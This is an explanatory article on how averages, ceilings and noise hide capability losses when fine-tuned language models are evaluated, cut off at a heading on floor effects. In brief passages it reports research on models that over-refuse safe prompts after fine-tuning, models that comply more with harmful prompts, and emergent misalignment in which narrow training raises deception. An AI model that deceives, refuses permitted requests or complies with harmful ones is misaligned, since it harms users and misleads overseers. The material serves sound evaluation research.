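# How ceilings and averages distort multi-dimension evaluations of fine-tuned models

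## What is compared when a fine-tuned model is evaluated

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on additional data, usually to make it better at one kind of work. A hospital might fine-tune a general chatbot on medical questions, or a law firm might use contracts. To find out whether the training worked, evaluators usually give the model the same tests before and after training, subtract the earlier scores from the later ones, and average the differences. Even if nobody makes a mistake, that average can be near zero or slightly positive when the model has become much worse at something.

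The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers build such models in stages. In pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Fine-tuning comes later and needs much less computing power. The report gives the example of further training on a large collection of radiological images. The same network handles every subject, so a change that helps with radiology can also alter the answers to arithmetic questions.

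Bengio and colleagues use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pre-trained. In a before-and-after comparison, the term is used more loosely for whatever model the evaluated training started from. Often a developer has already fine-tuned that model to follow instructions. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied what seven models lost in legal and medical training. They started only from instruction-tuned models because organisations commonly adapt another developer's finished model.

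### Benchmarks, judges and sub-scores

A benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for marking the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and treats each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, so a GSM8K score is evidence about mathematical reasoning only to the extent that the sample is representative.

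The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that the model answers correctly. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Someone deciding whether to deploy a fine-tuned model will nearly always want generalized accuracy, because users will not ask the benchmark's own questions.

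Exact matching does not work for open-ended answers, because a good explanation of a diagnosis can take many forms. For these, evaluators often use a judge, a second language model that grades each answer against written instructions. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used a judge at least in part, compared with 81.3% for exact matching. Their sample ends in 2024, and the share using judges may well be higher now.

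Thede and colleagues use a fairly careful judging procedure. The judge answers one narrow question at a time, such as whether a source text supports a single claim, and isn't told which model wrote the answer. It returns a label or a number between 0 and 1, and fixed rules combine these into a score. The team compared ten candidate judges and chose GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model whose marks correlated well with those of stronger ones. When they swapped judges, the measured changes varied by a standard deviation of 1.1 points on average. This is reassuring about the choice of judge, though agreement among language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Many evaluations are looser and ask the judge for one overall mark, for example from 1 to 5.

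The base and fine-tuned models answer the same items with the same prompts and generation settings, and their answers are marked the same way. Thede and colleagues ran every model three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Each model gets a sub-score for each benchmark, task category or judged quality, and the difference between the two models' sub-scores is the change on that dimension.

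An aggregate score combines the sub-scores into one number, most often their unweighted mean. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tests how fine-tuning on narrow data affects a model's behaviour elsewhere, computes its capability aggregate as the unweighted mean of three percentage-point differences and also reports the three scores separately. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) also gives each benchmark an equal share of the overall average. Equal shares are easy to explain, but they mean that the choice of benchmarks implicitly sets the weights. An evaluator who includes two knowledge tests and one arithmetic test gives knowledge twice the weight of arithmetic.

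### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They describe a general model before and after fine-tuning on medical questions, with 500 items in each row.

| Sub-score | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (trained domain) | 62% | 76% | +14 points |
| General knowledge | 97% | 96% | −1 point |
| Arithmetic | 90% | 78% | −12 points |
| **Mean of the three accuracy scores** | **83.0** | **83.3** | **+0.3 points** |
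| Judged helpfulness (1–5 scale) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |

The mean for the base model is (62 + 97 + 90) / 3 = 83.0, and for the fine-tuned model (76 + 96 + 78) / 3 = 83.3. The mean excludes helpfulness because it is measured in a different unit. The fine-tuned model answers 70 more medical questions correctly, 5 fewer general-knowledge questions and 60 fewer arithmetic questions, a net gain of 5 out of 1,500. It gets more than twice as many arithmetic questions wrong as the base model, 110 instead of 50, but someone who saw only the mean and the helpfulness score would conclude that the training had changed almost nothing.

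*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports the change on six standard benchmarks, and the change in their mean, for eight models fine-tuned on data about human cognition. GSM8K accuracy fell significantly in six of the eight models, including by 25 points in one with 0.6 billion parameters and by 12 points in one with 14 billion. If the other five benchmark scores had not changed, a 12-point drop would have lowered the mean by only 2 points.

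Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. These are relative changes, not percentage points. By the same measure, the arithmetic loss in the invented example is 12/90, or 13.3%. They also found that models whose average across all benchmarks had barely changed often had substantial losses in particular groups of abilities, most notably robustness, default behaviour and consistency over several turns of conversation.

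Gains and losses can also cancel within a single sub-score. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compares successive versions of a commercial model item by item on three benchmarks. From one version to the next, scores rose by 2.3, 7.3 and 1.9 points, but performance reliably fell on 5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the items. These upgrades may involve much more than fine-tuning, but gains and losses cancel in the same way.

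### How much of a change could be chance

Each score in the table would have come out somewhat differently with another 500 items. The standard error is the usual estimate of how much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items marked right or wrong, where p is the share correct and n the number of items:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the base model's arithmetic score is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from 87.4% to 92.6%.

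The fine-tuned model's 78% has a standard error of 1.9 points. To get the standard error of the difference, Miller squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 2.3 points. The 12-point loss is more than five times that, and an unlucky choice of items is not a serious explanation for it. The one-point fall in general knowledge has a standard error of 1.2 points and could easily be nothing. For the 0.3-point rise in the aggregate the figure is 1.3 points. So the number most likely to appear in a headline is indistinguishable from zero, and the arithmetic loss underneath it is beyond reasonable doubt. (Both models answered the same items, and a calculation that pairs their answers usually gives a smaller standard error still.)

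For marks on a scale, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual marks divided by √n. An evaluator therefore has to keep the individual marks, because the two helpfulness means of 4.6 alone don't give the standard error.

The formula assumes that the items are independent draws from the wider population, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The formula also suits generalized accuracy better than benchmark accuracy. NIST found that it makes the interval too wide for an evaluator who cares only about the fixed set of questions.

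Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for such calculations and includes a re-analysis of one public ranking, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

### When a loss counts as a hidden regression

Engineers call the loss of an ability that the base model had a regression. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, a study of models that train on their own output, gives a formal definition of the kind that a rising score can conceal. A model's abilities form a list of K scores, each between 0 and 1, and a round of training changes each score by some amount δ. The evaluator names one target ability, a set P of protected abilities, and a tolerance ε. The training causes a hidden regression when

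δ(target) > 0, and δ(j) < −ε for at least one ability j in P.

In the invented table, the target is medicine, with δ = +0.14. If the evaluator protects general knowledge and arithmetic and sets the tolerance at 0.05, or 5 points, the result is a hidden regression because arithmetic fell by 0.12. General knowledge fell by only 0.01, which is within the tolerance, but a larger drop in one protected ability is enough. The definition does not use the aggregate, so the verdict would be the same if the mean had gone up by ten points.

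Whether a change counts as a hidden regression depends on the tolerance, ε. In Lin's example, an automated research agent finds a way to raise the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt by 6%, but the same change cuts the diversity of solutions by 4% and accuracy on hard cases by 1%. If these figures are read as percentage points, the loss of diversity is a hidden regression at a tolerance of 2 points, but the change passes at a tolerance of 5.

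Papers differ in how they classify capability losses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* flags a capability drop of more than 5 points when misbehaviour has also increased. In the invented table, a 5-point tolerance would flag nothing if applied to the aggregate, but would flag the arithmetic loss if applied to each sub-score. Thede and colleagues instead sort relative changes into bands, from "none" (a fall of less than 1%) to "catastrophic" (more than 20%). Their bands would label the arithmetic loss "major". The general-knowledge change would be "minor", since 1/97 is just over 1%, even though a fall of that size could easily be due to chance.

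Lin's definition has the same weakness because it treats measured changes as exact. Lin also proposes a version that allows for noise, which rejects a training method if the probability that any protected ability falls by more than ε exceeds a set limit. With the standard errors above and a 5-point tolerance, a normal approximation puts the probability of such a fall at about 99.9% for arithmetic and below 0.1% for general knowledge. This rule seems better, but Lin did not test it in the paper's main experiments because the controller tracked a single score. The paper is therefore a better source for the definition than for how often hidden regressions occur.

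Lin concedes that the evaluator has to name the protected abilities in advance and that a tolerance will not detect losses in any others. If the invented evaluation had left out arithmetic, its two remaining accuracy scores would have averaged 79.5 before fine-tuning and 86.0 after, and the fine-tuning would have looked like a clear success.

### Three distortions, and the order of work

Scores on even a well-chosen list of abilities can mislead in three ways. First, a sub-score near its ceiling, such as 97% on general knowledge, leaves little room to show a gain, and the questions may be so easy that a weakened model still answers them correctly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, meaning that they no longer separated the leading models well. Second, averaging lets a 14-point gain in medicine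 offset a 12-point loss in arithmetic, whether or not the model's users would accept that trade. Third, a judge whose marks already average 4.6 out of 5 may give the same mark to answers of noticeably different quality, so an unchanged helpfulness score is weak evidence that helpfulness has not changed.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, divides an evaluation into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. For a fine-tuned model, most of the protection against these distortions has to come before the tests are run, when the evaluator decides what to test outside the training domain, checks that each sub-score can still rise or fall, and chooses and tests the judge's scoring scale. Once both models have answered, the evaluator compares them item by item,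 and only then decides whether and how to combine the sub-scores. With enough data, item response theory (statistical models that estimate a model's ability and each item's difficulty from the same answers) can replace raw percentages, and related methods can put whole benchmarks and several abilities on common scales. The evaluator then reports the result alongside the sub-scores and claims no more than the evidence supports.

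## Choosing what to test outside the training domain

Tests for the trained domain are usually easy to find. For example, an evaluator can give a medical exam to a model trained on medical questions. Choosing which other abilities to test is harder, because nobody can test them all, and a model can lose one almost completely while most of the others improve. The evaluator should choose before training starts, so that the results can't influence the choice.

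### Why training on one task can damage another

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) traces the idea to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Later researchers used "alignment tax" for a related loss, which occurs when developers train a model to follow human preferences. Much of the work before 2025 tried to limit these losses, for example by penalising changes to important weights or by mixing old examples into the new data.

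Ordinary fine-tuning does not protect abilities outside the new task. The training algorithm lowers the error on the new examples without measuring the effect on other abilities, such as arithmetic. If an ability depends on weights that the new task alters, it can collapse while related abilities barely change.

In a more specific theory, Abro and Tahir treat the change in each weight matrix as the sum of a structured part, which encodes the new task, and a residue that resembles random noise and builds up over thousands of training steps. When they removed the residue, the models recovered an average of 81% of their lost performance and kept 97% of their scores on the trained tasks. This fits the theory but does not establish it, because averaging the old and new weights recovered 76% and kept just as much of the trained task. Developers have a practical reason to test for such losses, since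 they can often repair the ones they find.

### Fourteen fine-tunes and nine benchmarks

The same paper has unusually complete before-and-after results. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each on seven tasks, one at a time. The tasks were medical exam questions (MedQA), logic puzzles about short texts (ReClor), yes/no questions with and without a passage (BoolQ and StrategyQA), pronoun puzzles (Winogrande), judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and picking out sentences that answer a question (WikiQA). Every run updated all the weights, with the same settings and three passes over the data.

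They then compared each of the 14 fine-tuned models with its base on nine benchmarks outside the training tasks. They called a result damaged if the score fell by at least 3 points, improved if it rose by at least 3 points, and unchanged otherwise. Of the 126 results, 30 were damaged, 55 improved and 41 unchanged. Thirteen of the 14 models had at least one damaged result.

The worst case was Qwen after medical training. Its score on the medical questions rose from 63.1% to 75.3%, a gain of 12.2 points. These are its scores on the other nine benchmarks, with the changes calculated before rounding:

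| Benchmark | Before | After medical training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 93.0% | 1.1% | −91.8 |
| Math-500 (harder mathematics) | 53.2% | 26.4% | −26.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 47.7% | 36.7% | −10.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 34.6% | 30.3% | −4.3 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 84.6% | 82.7% | −1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86.4% | 91.4% | +5.0 |
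| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.5% | 75.5% | +10.0 |
| MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 60.4% | 75.5% | +15.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 50.6% | 87.8% | +37.2 |
| **Mean of the nine** | **64.0** | **56.4** | **−7.6** |

The fall in GSM8K is twelve times the fall in the mean. If the evaluator had left GSM8K out, the mean of the other eight would have risen from 60.4 to 63.3, and the medical model would have looked like an all-round improvement even though its Math-500 score had halved. (Part of the GSM8K collapse may come from answers in a form that the scorer could not read, which a comparison of individual answers can check.)

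The same medical data, with the same training settings, lowered Llama's GSM8K score by only 1.6 points. The only benchmark it damaged was MNLI, where Llama's score fell by 3.6 points. On TriviaQA, Llama gained between 12 and 21 points in all seven of its fine-tunes, while Qwen never gained and lost more than 10 points in four. So a developer who has checked a dataset on one base model cannot assume that another will lose the same abilities.

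Abro and Tahir used small models and ran each fine-tune with a single random seed. Another run of the medical training might produce a much smaller collapse, or one in a different area. They also used the same recipe throughout and did not adjust it to limit forgetting, which a careful developer might do. The result of 13 out of 14 is therefore good evidence that severe damage can accompany a successful fine-tune, but not of how often commercial fine-tunes cause damage.

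Abro and Tahir set the 3-point threshold at about three times the 1-point drift they had measured in their evaluation setup, which does not account for the choice of questions. Math-500 has 500 items, so at scores near 50% the difference between two models has a standard error of about 3.2 points, ignoring the fact that both models answer the same questions. A 3-point change is therefore roughly one standard error. Nineteen of the 30 losses were between 3 and 10 points, and a few of those may be due to chance. The other 11 were larger, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

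### What a small general suite misses

The scores in the paper's appendix also allow a count for each benchmark across all 14 fine-tunes:

| Benchmark | Damaged | Improved | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Math-500 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| IFEval | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| TriviaQA | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| MNLI | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| TruthfulQA | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 10 | 4 |
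| MMLU | 0 | 13 | 1 |

An evaluator who used only MMLU and HellaSwag, two of the most familiar general tests for language models, would have found no damage in any of the 14 models. Adding ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, which are also popular, would have identified only three of the 13 damaged models, and the medical version of Qwen would have passed with an average gain of 16.8 points.

On those four benchmarks, the model chooses among options. On GSM8K, Math-500, IFEval and TriviaQA, where 23 of the 30 losses occurred, it has to write the answer itself. The training tasks had short, fixed answers, so it seems plausible that the models got better at choosing answers and worse at writing them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's GSM8K score stayed above 91% after training on BoolQ, WikiQA and RTE, whose answers are just as short as those in MedQA.

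Scores on multiple-choice tests can also fall. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* deliberately trains models on harmful or wrong answers, including a dataset of incorrect legal advice. After training on the legal advice, its eight models lost an average of 10.6 points on ARC-Challenge, 5.6 on GSM8K and only 0.3 on IFEval. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in the table, so testing only GSM8K and Math-500 would not be enough either.

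An evaluator who tests more benchmarks is much less likely to miss damage. The most common number of damaged benchmarks in Abro and Tahir's experiment was two out of nine. If an evaluator had picked three of the nine at random, the chance of missing both would be (7 × 6 × 5) / (9 × 8 × 7), or 42%. With six benchmarks it falls to 8%. Even that is optimistic for real evaluations, because the nine benchmarks test only a small selection of what the models could do before training.

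### Improvements outnumbered losses

Improvements in this experiment outnumbered losses by 55 to 30, and by 30 to 11 among changes of more than 10 points. Of the 13 models with a damaged benchmark, 11 still had a higher nine-benchmark mean than their base. Llama after StrategyQA training is typical. It lost 17.0 points on GSM8K, 9.3 on IFEval and 4.8 on Math-500, but its mean rose from 56.0 to 57.3 because it gained about 18 points on MMLU and 21 on TriviaQA.

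Some of these gains probably reflect little improvement in knowledge or reasoning. Qwen's HellaSwag score rose from 50.6% to between 85.3% and 88.5% after each of the seven fine-tunes, whether the data concerned medicine or pronouns. Such a uniform jump suggests that the models learned to give a choice in the form the test expects, rather than that all seven datasets improved their common sense. These seven results and three large gains by Qwen on IFEval make up ten of the 12 improvements above 20 points. The gains are still useful to anyone who needs the model to choose among options, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning makes a model more capable in general.

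An evaluator should therefore apply the same threshold and scrutiny to gains as to losses. Searching only for losses will make fine-tuning look worse than it is, and accepting each unexpected gain at face value will make it look better than it is.

### Near the training data and far from it

Untrained abilities differ in how closely they resemble the training data, and a test close to that data can give the opposite result from a distant one. For example, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes models trained to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. Besides the arithmetic losses already described, the paper reports how the models did on psychology experiments absent from the training data.

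One measure is the share of the available information about people's choices that a model captures, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect prediction). On 15 unseen experiments, fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.37 to 0.45. It raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.34 to 0.43 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 0.31 to 0.40. An evaluator could truthfully report from these results that the training had carried over to new tasks, but the 14-billion-parameter model also lost 12 points on GSM8K.

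Unseen tasks of the same kind also separate models that look alike on the training distribution. After fine-tuning, all 14 models in the study predicted the familiar experiments better than the best base model did, but only three did so on the unseen experiments. An evaluation needs both near tests like this one, which show how far the new skill generalizes, and tests on distant tasks, which show how much fine-tuning weakened other abilities.

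Sometimes a model gets worse at the subject it was trained on. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training Qwen3-14B on mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. The training improved the model on the kind of problem it practised. But in thinking mode, where the model writes out long reasoning before answering, its score on AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, fell from 0.458 to 0.222.

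In Verma's evaluation, the base model scored 0.458 ± 0.025 across four random seeds and the fine-tuned model scored 0.222 ± 0.033 across three. These are 95% intervals, so luck in generating the answers does not explain the drop, but they do not cover variation between training runs. Verma also warns that a model can look fine with greedy decoding, where it always takes the most likely next word, and still show a loss in thinking mode. A test plan should therefore specify the kind of mathematics problem and the mode in which the model will answer, rather than just list "mathematics".

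Two other versions of the 14-billion-parameter model kept their AIME scores. One learned by imitating a teacher model and scored 0.475. The other used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and scored 0.467. Verma attributes the difference to the layers that turn words into numbers and back again, which full fine-tuning alters and the LoRA run left untouched. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because imitation is a different training objective, as Verma acknowledges, and the LoRA model had trained for 100 steps, compared with 200 for the fully fine-tuned one.

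The distant tests are still worth running when a developer uses LoRA. The models of human cognition were trained with LoRA and still lost arithmetic ability. Abro and Tahir also trained LoRA versions of their 14 models. Training on the medical data this way preserved most of Qwen's GSM8K score, at 90.2%, but training on the pronoun puzzles lowered its HellaSwag score from 50.6% to 6.1%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model was probably failing to give a readable choice, which a user would also notice.

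### Refusals need tests in both directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change which requests a model refuses. Abro and Tahir measured this in six of their 14 models, none of which had trained on safety data. They used a set of harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. GPT-4o classified the answers.

After WikiQA training, Qwen's refusal of harmful prompts rose from 97% to 100%, but its wrongful refusal of safe prompts also rose, from 2.8% to 15.6% (7 prompts to 39). Much of the change was therefore reluctance to answer, which would have looked like improved safety if only harmful prompts had been tested. The rise to 100% is also weak evidence of a real change, because the unmodified Qwen model scored 95%, 96% and 97% in three separate evaluations.

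Training on the pronoun puzzles had the opposite effect. Qwen's refusal of harmful prompts fell from 96% to 81%, and its wrongful refusals fell from 2.8% to 0.8%. The two rates moved in the same direction in all six models. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly shifted their general willingness to answer, with little sign that it changed their judgement about what is harmful. An evaluator who tested only harmful prompts would prefer the over-cautious model to the permissive one, and testing only safe prompts would reverse that preference.

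The refusal rate also doesn't measure how harmful a model's answers are when it complies. After the pronoun training, Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 88% to 75.5%. On a separate test that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, Llama's average score roughly tripled, from 0.048 to 0.140.

### Drawing up the list before training

The medical version of Qwen shows why the list of tests should be fixed early. Someone who chose the tests afterwards could pick the four damaged benchmarks and report an average loss of 33.5 points, or pick the four improved ones and report an average gain of 16.8. Both figures would be arithmetically correct. A dated list prevents this kind of selection, and running the base model on the tests straight away also shows whether they work before any money is spent on training.

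The list should start from use. If the medical model will also calculate doses, summarise letters and answer patients in Spanish, each of those is a candidate, and the evaluator should mark the ones that must not get worse. This is the set of protected abilities in Lin's definition of a hidden regression. Use alone won't produce a complete list, because people do things with a model that its developer did not expect. The results above suggest a few additions for almost any fine-tune:

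- a task that needs several steps of written working, such as arithmetic
- factual questions without answer options
- instructions with requirements that a program can check
- harmful prompts, together with safe prompts that resemble them
- at least one task in each mode that users can select, such as thinking mode

The losses Thede and colleagues found would also justify adding rephrased questions, other languages and multi-turn conversations. These tests take more work to build than downloading MMLU, but they cover abilities that a general knowledge test doesn't measure.

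The evaluator then has to check that the tests are outside the training domain, which a benchmark's title does not reliably show. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* labels each of its 3,202 test items with one of 15 subject categories, including "other". A language model proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand. For each fine-tuned model, they removed every item whose subject appeared in even one training example, except items labelled "other". They removed the same items from the base model's results, so both models were compared on the same questions.

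This strict rule can remove many test items. One training dataset of invented facts covered so many subjects that only 49.8% of the test items remained. For a dataset of incorrect science answers, the rule left 49 of the 400 items about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and the researchers dropped that category for that dataset because they required at least 100. Someone planning an evaluation should run this check early, while there is still time to find more items.

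The overlapping items are still worth keeping in a separate group. When the same researchers trained models to give wrong mathematical answers, GSM8K scores fell by an average of 22.6 points. The researchers excluded this drop from their measure of capability loss elsewhere because it shows that the models learned what they were trained to do. In an ordinary fine-tune, scores on the overlapping items show whether the training worked.

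Each test also needs enough items to detect the loss that the evaluator cares about. Suppose a model scores 90% on arithmetic and a fall to 85% would matter. With 200 items, Miller's formula for two separate scores gives a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or 3.3 points, so a 5-point loss is only one and a half standard errors and could easily be missed. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.5 points and the same loss is more than three standard errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses 200 GSM8K items, which is reasonable for an average over eight models but few for judging any one of them.

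### Control fine-tunes

A before-and-after comparison shows that a model changed, but not whether the cause was the content of the training data or just the length of training, the learning rate, and the answer format. To separate these, a developer can train a matched control, which is a second copy of the base model trained with the same settings on data that differ only in the feature under study.

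*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses matched controls on a large scale to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For 12 of its 13 harmful datasets, the control uses the same prompts with good answers. The paper measures misbehaviour on a scale where 0 means no change from the base model and 1 means the worst possible rate. Models trained on the bad answers averaged 0.233, and their controls averaged −0.023. Since the controls were trained on the same subjects in the same format, the bad answers are the likely cause of the misbehaviour.

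The control can also correct the size of an effect. Compared with their base models, the models trained on bad answers rose by 0.429 on deception, while the controls fell by 0.114. Ordinary training on those prompts had made the models somewhat less deceptive, so the bad answers accounted for a difference of 0.543. On capability, the models trained on bad answers lost 1.36 points on average and the controls gained 0.14, so the training procedure alone is unlikely to have caused the loss.

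Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, the control for insecure code, reached 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code controls were also the only type that did not reuse the original prompts. The researchers accept that training on code in general may explain part of the result for that model. A control that matches only the subject and format leaves room for this doubt.

Looser controls can still test whether just any fine-tuning would have helped. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* compares its models with versions of Llama that other developers fine-tuned to follow general instructions. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the psychology data reduced its average prediction error on the psychology experiments from 0.92 to 0.64, while one of the general versions scored 0.98. This is good evidence that not just any fine-tuning would have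 helped. The comparison cannot show which feature of the psychology data mattered, since the general models differ in their data, their training methods and much else.

For the hypothetical medical model, whose arithmetic score fell from 90% to 78%, a suitable control would train on the same number of general questions, with answers of the same length and format. Suppose the control scores 81% on the same 500 arithmetic items. Its 9-point loss is about four standard errors, so it is very likely real. The 3-point gap between the control and the medical model has a standard error of 2.6 points and may be due to chance. The developer should then look first at the training settings and answer format, because replacing the medical questions would probably not restore the arithmetic score. If the control had stayed at 90%, the developer should look at the medical data instead.

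A control roughly doubles the cost of training, so many developers will not want to train one for every version. They can wait until the first comparison shows a loss that matters, if they have kept the exact settings, the order of the data and the original base model. At that point, they could also consider repeating the medical training with a new random seed, because one run on each dataset cannot show whether a difference comes from the data or from ordinary variation between training runs.

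## Checking whether each sub-score has room to move

Once the tests are chosen, the evaluator can run the base model on all of them before training. The results show how far each sub-score could rise and how much ability the model could lose before a sub-score fell noticeably. If the base score is 97%, it can rise by only three points, and a substantial loss of ability might barely lower it.

### What a ceiling does to a before-and-after difference

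In the invented example, the base model answers 97% of 500 general-knowledge questions correctly. It has 15 errors left, so training can raise the score by at most 3 points. Using the standard error for two separate scores, a gain is significant at the 95% level only if the fine-tuned model reaches about 98.8%, which means removing 9 of the 15 errors. On the medical questions, where the base model scores 62%, removing 30 of 190 errors is enough for a significant gain.

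Medical researchers check questionnaires in a similar way. *Measurement properties of the Western Ontario Shoulder Instability Index in Dutch patients* counts a ceiling effect when more than 15% of patients have the highest possible score. It also counts the patients whose scores are so close to the maximum that the questionnaire could not detect any improvement. The same check works for a benchmark. With 100 general-knowledge questions instead of 500, even a rise from 97% to a perfect score would not be significant.

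Verma documents a case on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, in which a model trained with the help of a stronger teacher scored 90.5% and its base scored 89.5%. With 200 questions each, the difference has a standard error of 3.0 points, so the gain is a third of one standard error. The trained model would have had to cut the base's 21 errors to about 10 for the test to detect an improvement. A low score can also wrongly suggest room to improve, as in an earlier version of the evaluation, where the same model looked broken because a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) cut off its reasoning before it gave an answer.

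The highest attainable score may also be below 100%, because a model that solves every sound question can still lose points on those that are badly written or have wrong answer keys. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions as badly written and corrected the answer to one more.

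The usual standard error formula fails at a perfect score. For 50 right answers out of 50, it gives √(1 × 0 / 50) = 0, which implies no uncertainty, yet a model with a true error rate of 5.8% would get all 50 right about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It also finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the model's answers, perform poorly, and it recommends Bayesian intervals or classical methods designed for small samples.

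### Why losses appear late

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing losses from different starting scores. An alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of items answered correctly. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 98.2% has log-odds of 4. The table shows how many percentage points a model loses each time its log-odds fall by one unit.

| Log-odds before | Score before | Score after a one-unit fall | Points lost |
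|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |

A one-unit drop in log-odds lowers a score of 98.2% to 95.3%, but a score of 50% to 26.9%. A model that starts near the ceiling can therefore lose a good deal of ability while its score barely moves, and the score can then fall quickly if the damage continues.

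Random variation also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the effect does. A small change in log-odds moves the score by roughly p(1 − p) times that change, while the standard error is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). At 98.2%, the effect is about 14 times smaller than at 50%, but the standard error is only 3.8 times smaller. With 500 items, a fall of one log-odds unit is 7.7 standard errors from 50%, but only 2.6 from 98.2%.

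Using log-odds assumes that a step of a given size represents the same loss of ability everywhere on the scale. This is reasonable if the items are of similar difficulty, but much less so if most are trivial and a few are very hard. Item response theory suits that case better. Log-odds are also unstable near a perfect score. On a 500-item test, going from two errors to one raises them by 0.7, about as much as going from 50% to 67% correct, and with no errors they are infinite.

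Log-odds are useful for checking a tolerance. A 5-point tolerance allows a fall from 62% to 57%, which is 0.2 units of log-odds, or from 97% to 92%, which is 1.0. The same tolerance is therefore about five times as lenient, in log-odds, for the sub-score nearer the ceiling.

### Gains that look larger than they are

A ceiling can also make a gain look too large. If a model goes from 98% to 99% on 500 items, a developer can truthfully report that training halved the errors, but the difference is five questions, or 1.3 standard errors. If the error rate fell from 40% to 20% on the same test, the difference would be about seven standard errors. A reader who sees only the percentage of errors removed can't tell these two cases apart.

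Dividing a gain by the spread of the scores can also exaggerate it. *A participatory fall-prevention education program (APREAL) for older inpatients* reports a before-and-after trial in which patients' safe-behaviour scores rose from 22.8 to 31.3 out of 32. That is a large improvement by any measure, but almost everyone finished near the maximum, so the final scores had a standard deviation of only 0.96. The paper warns that this narrow spread may have inflated its standardized effect of 2.19.

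Evaluators can also easily blame the ceiling for a small gain without evidence. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that reached a 98.5% pass rate, the effective ceiling of its test. Between two successive experiments, the measured benefit fell from 10.0 points to 6.5, as expected near a ceiling. However, the 95% interval for that drop ran from −4.0 to +10.5 points, so chance could explain all of it. An earlier version of the paper presented the high pass rates and the shrinking benefit as one finding, but the current version keeps only the claim about pass rates.

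### Floor effects

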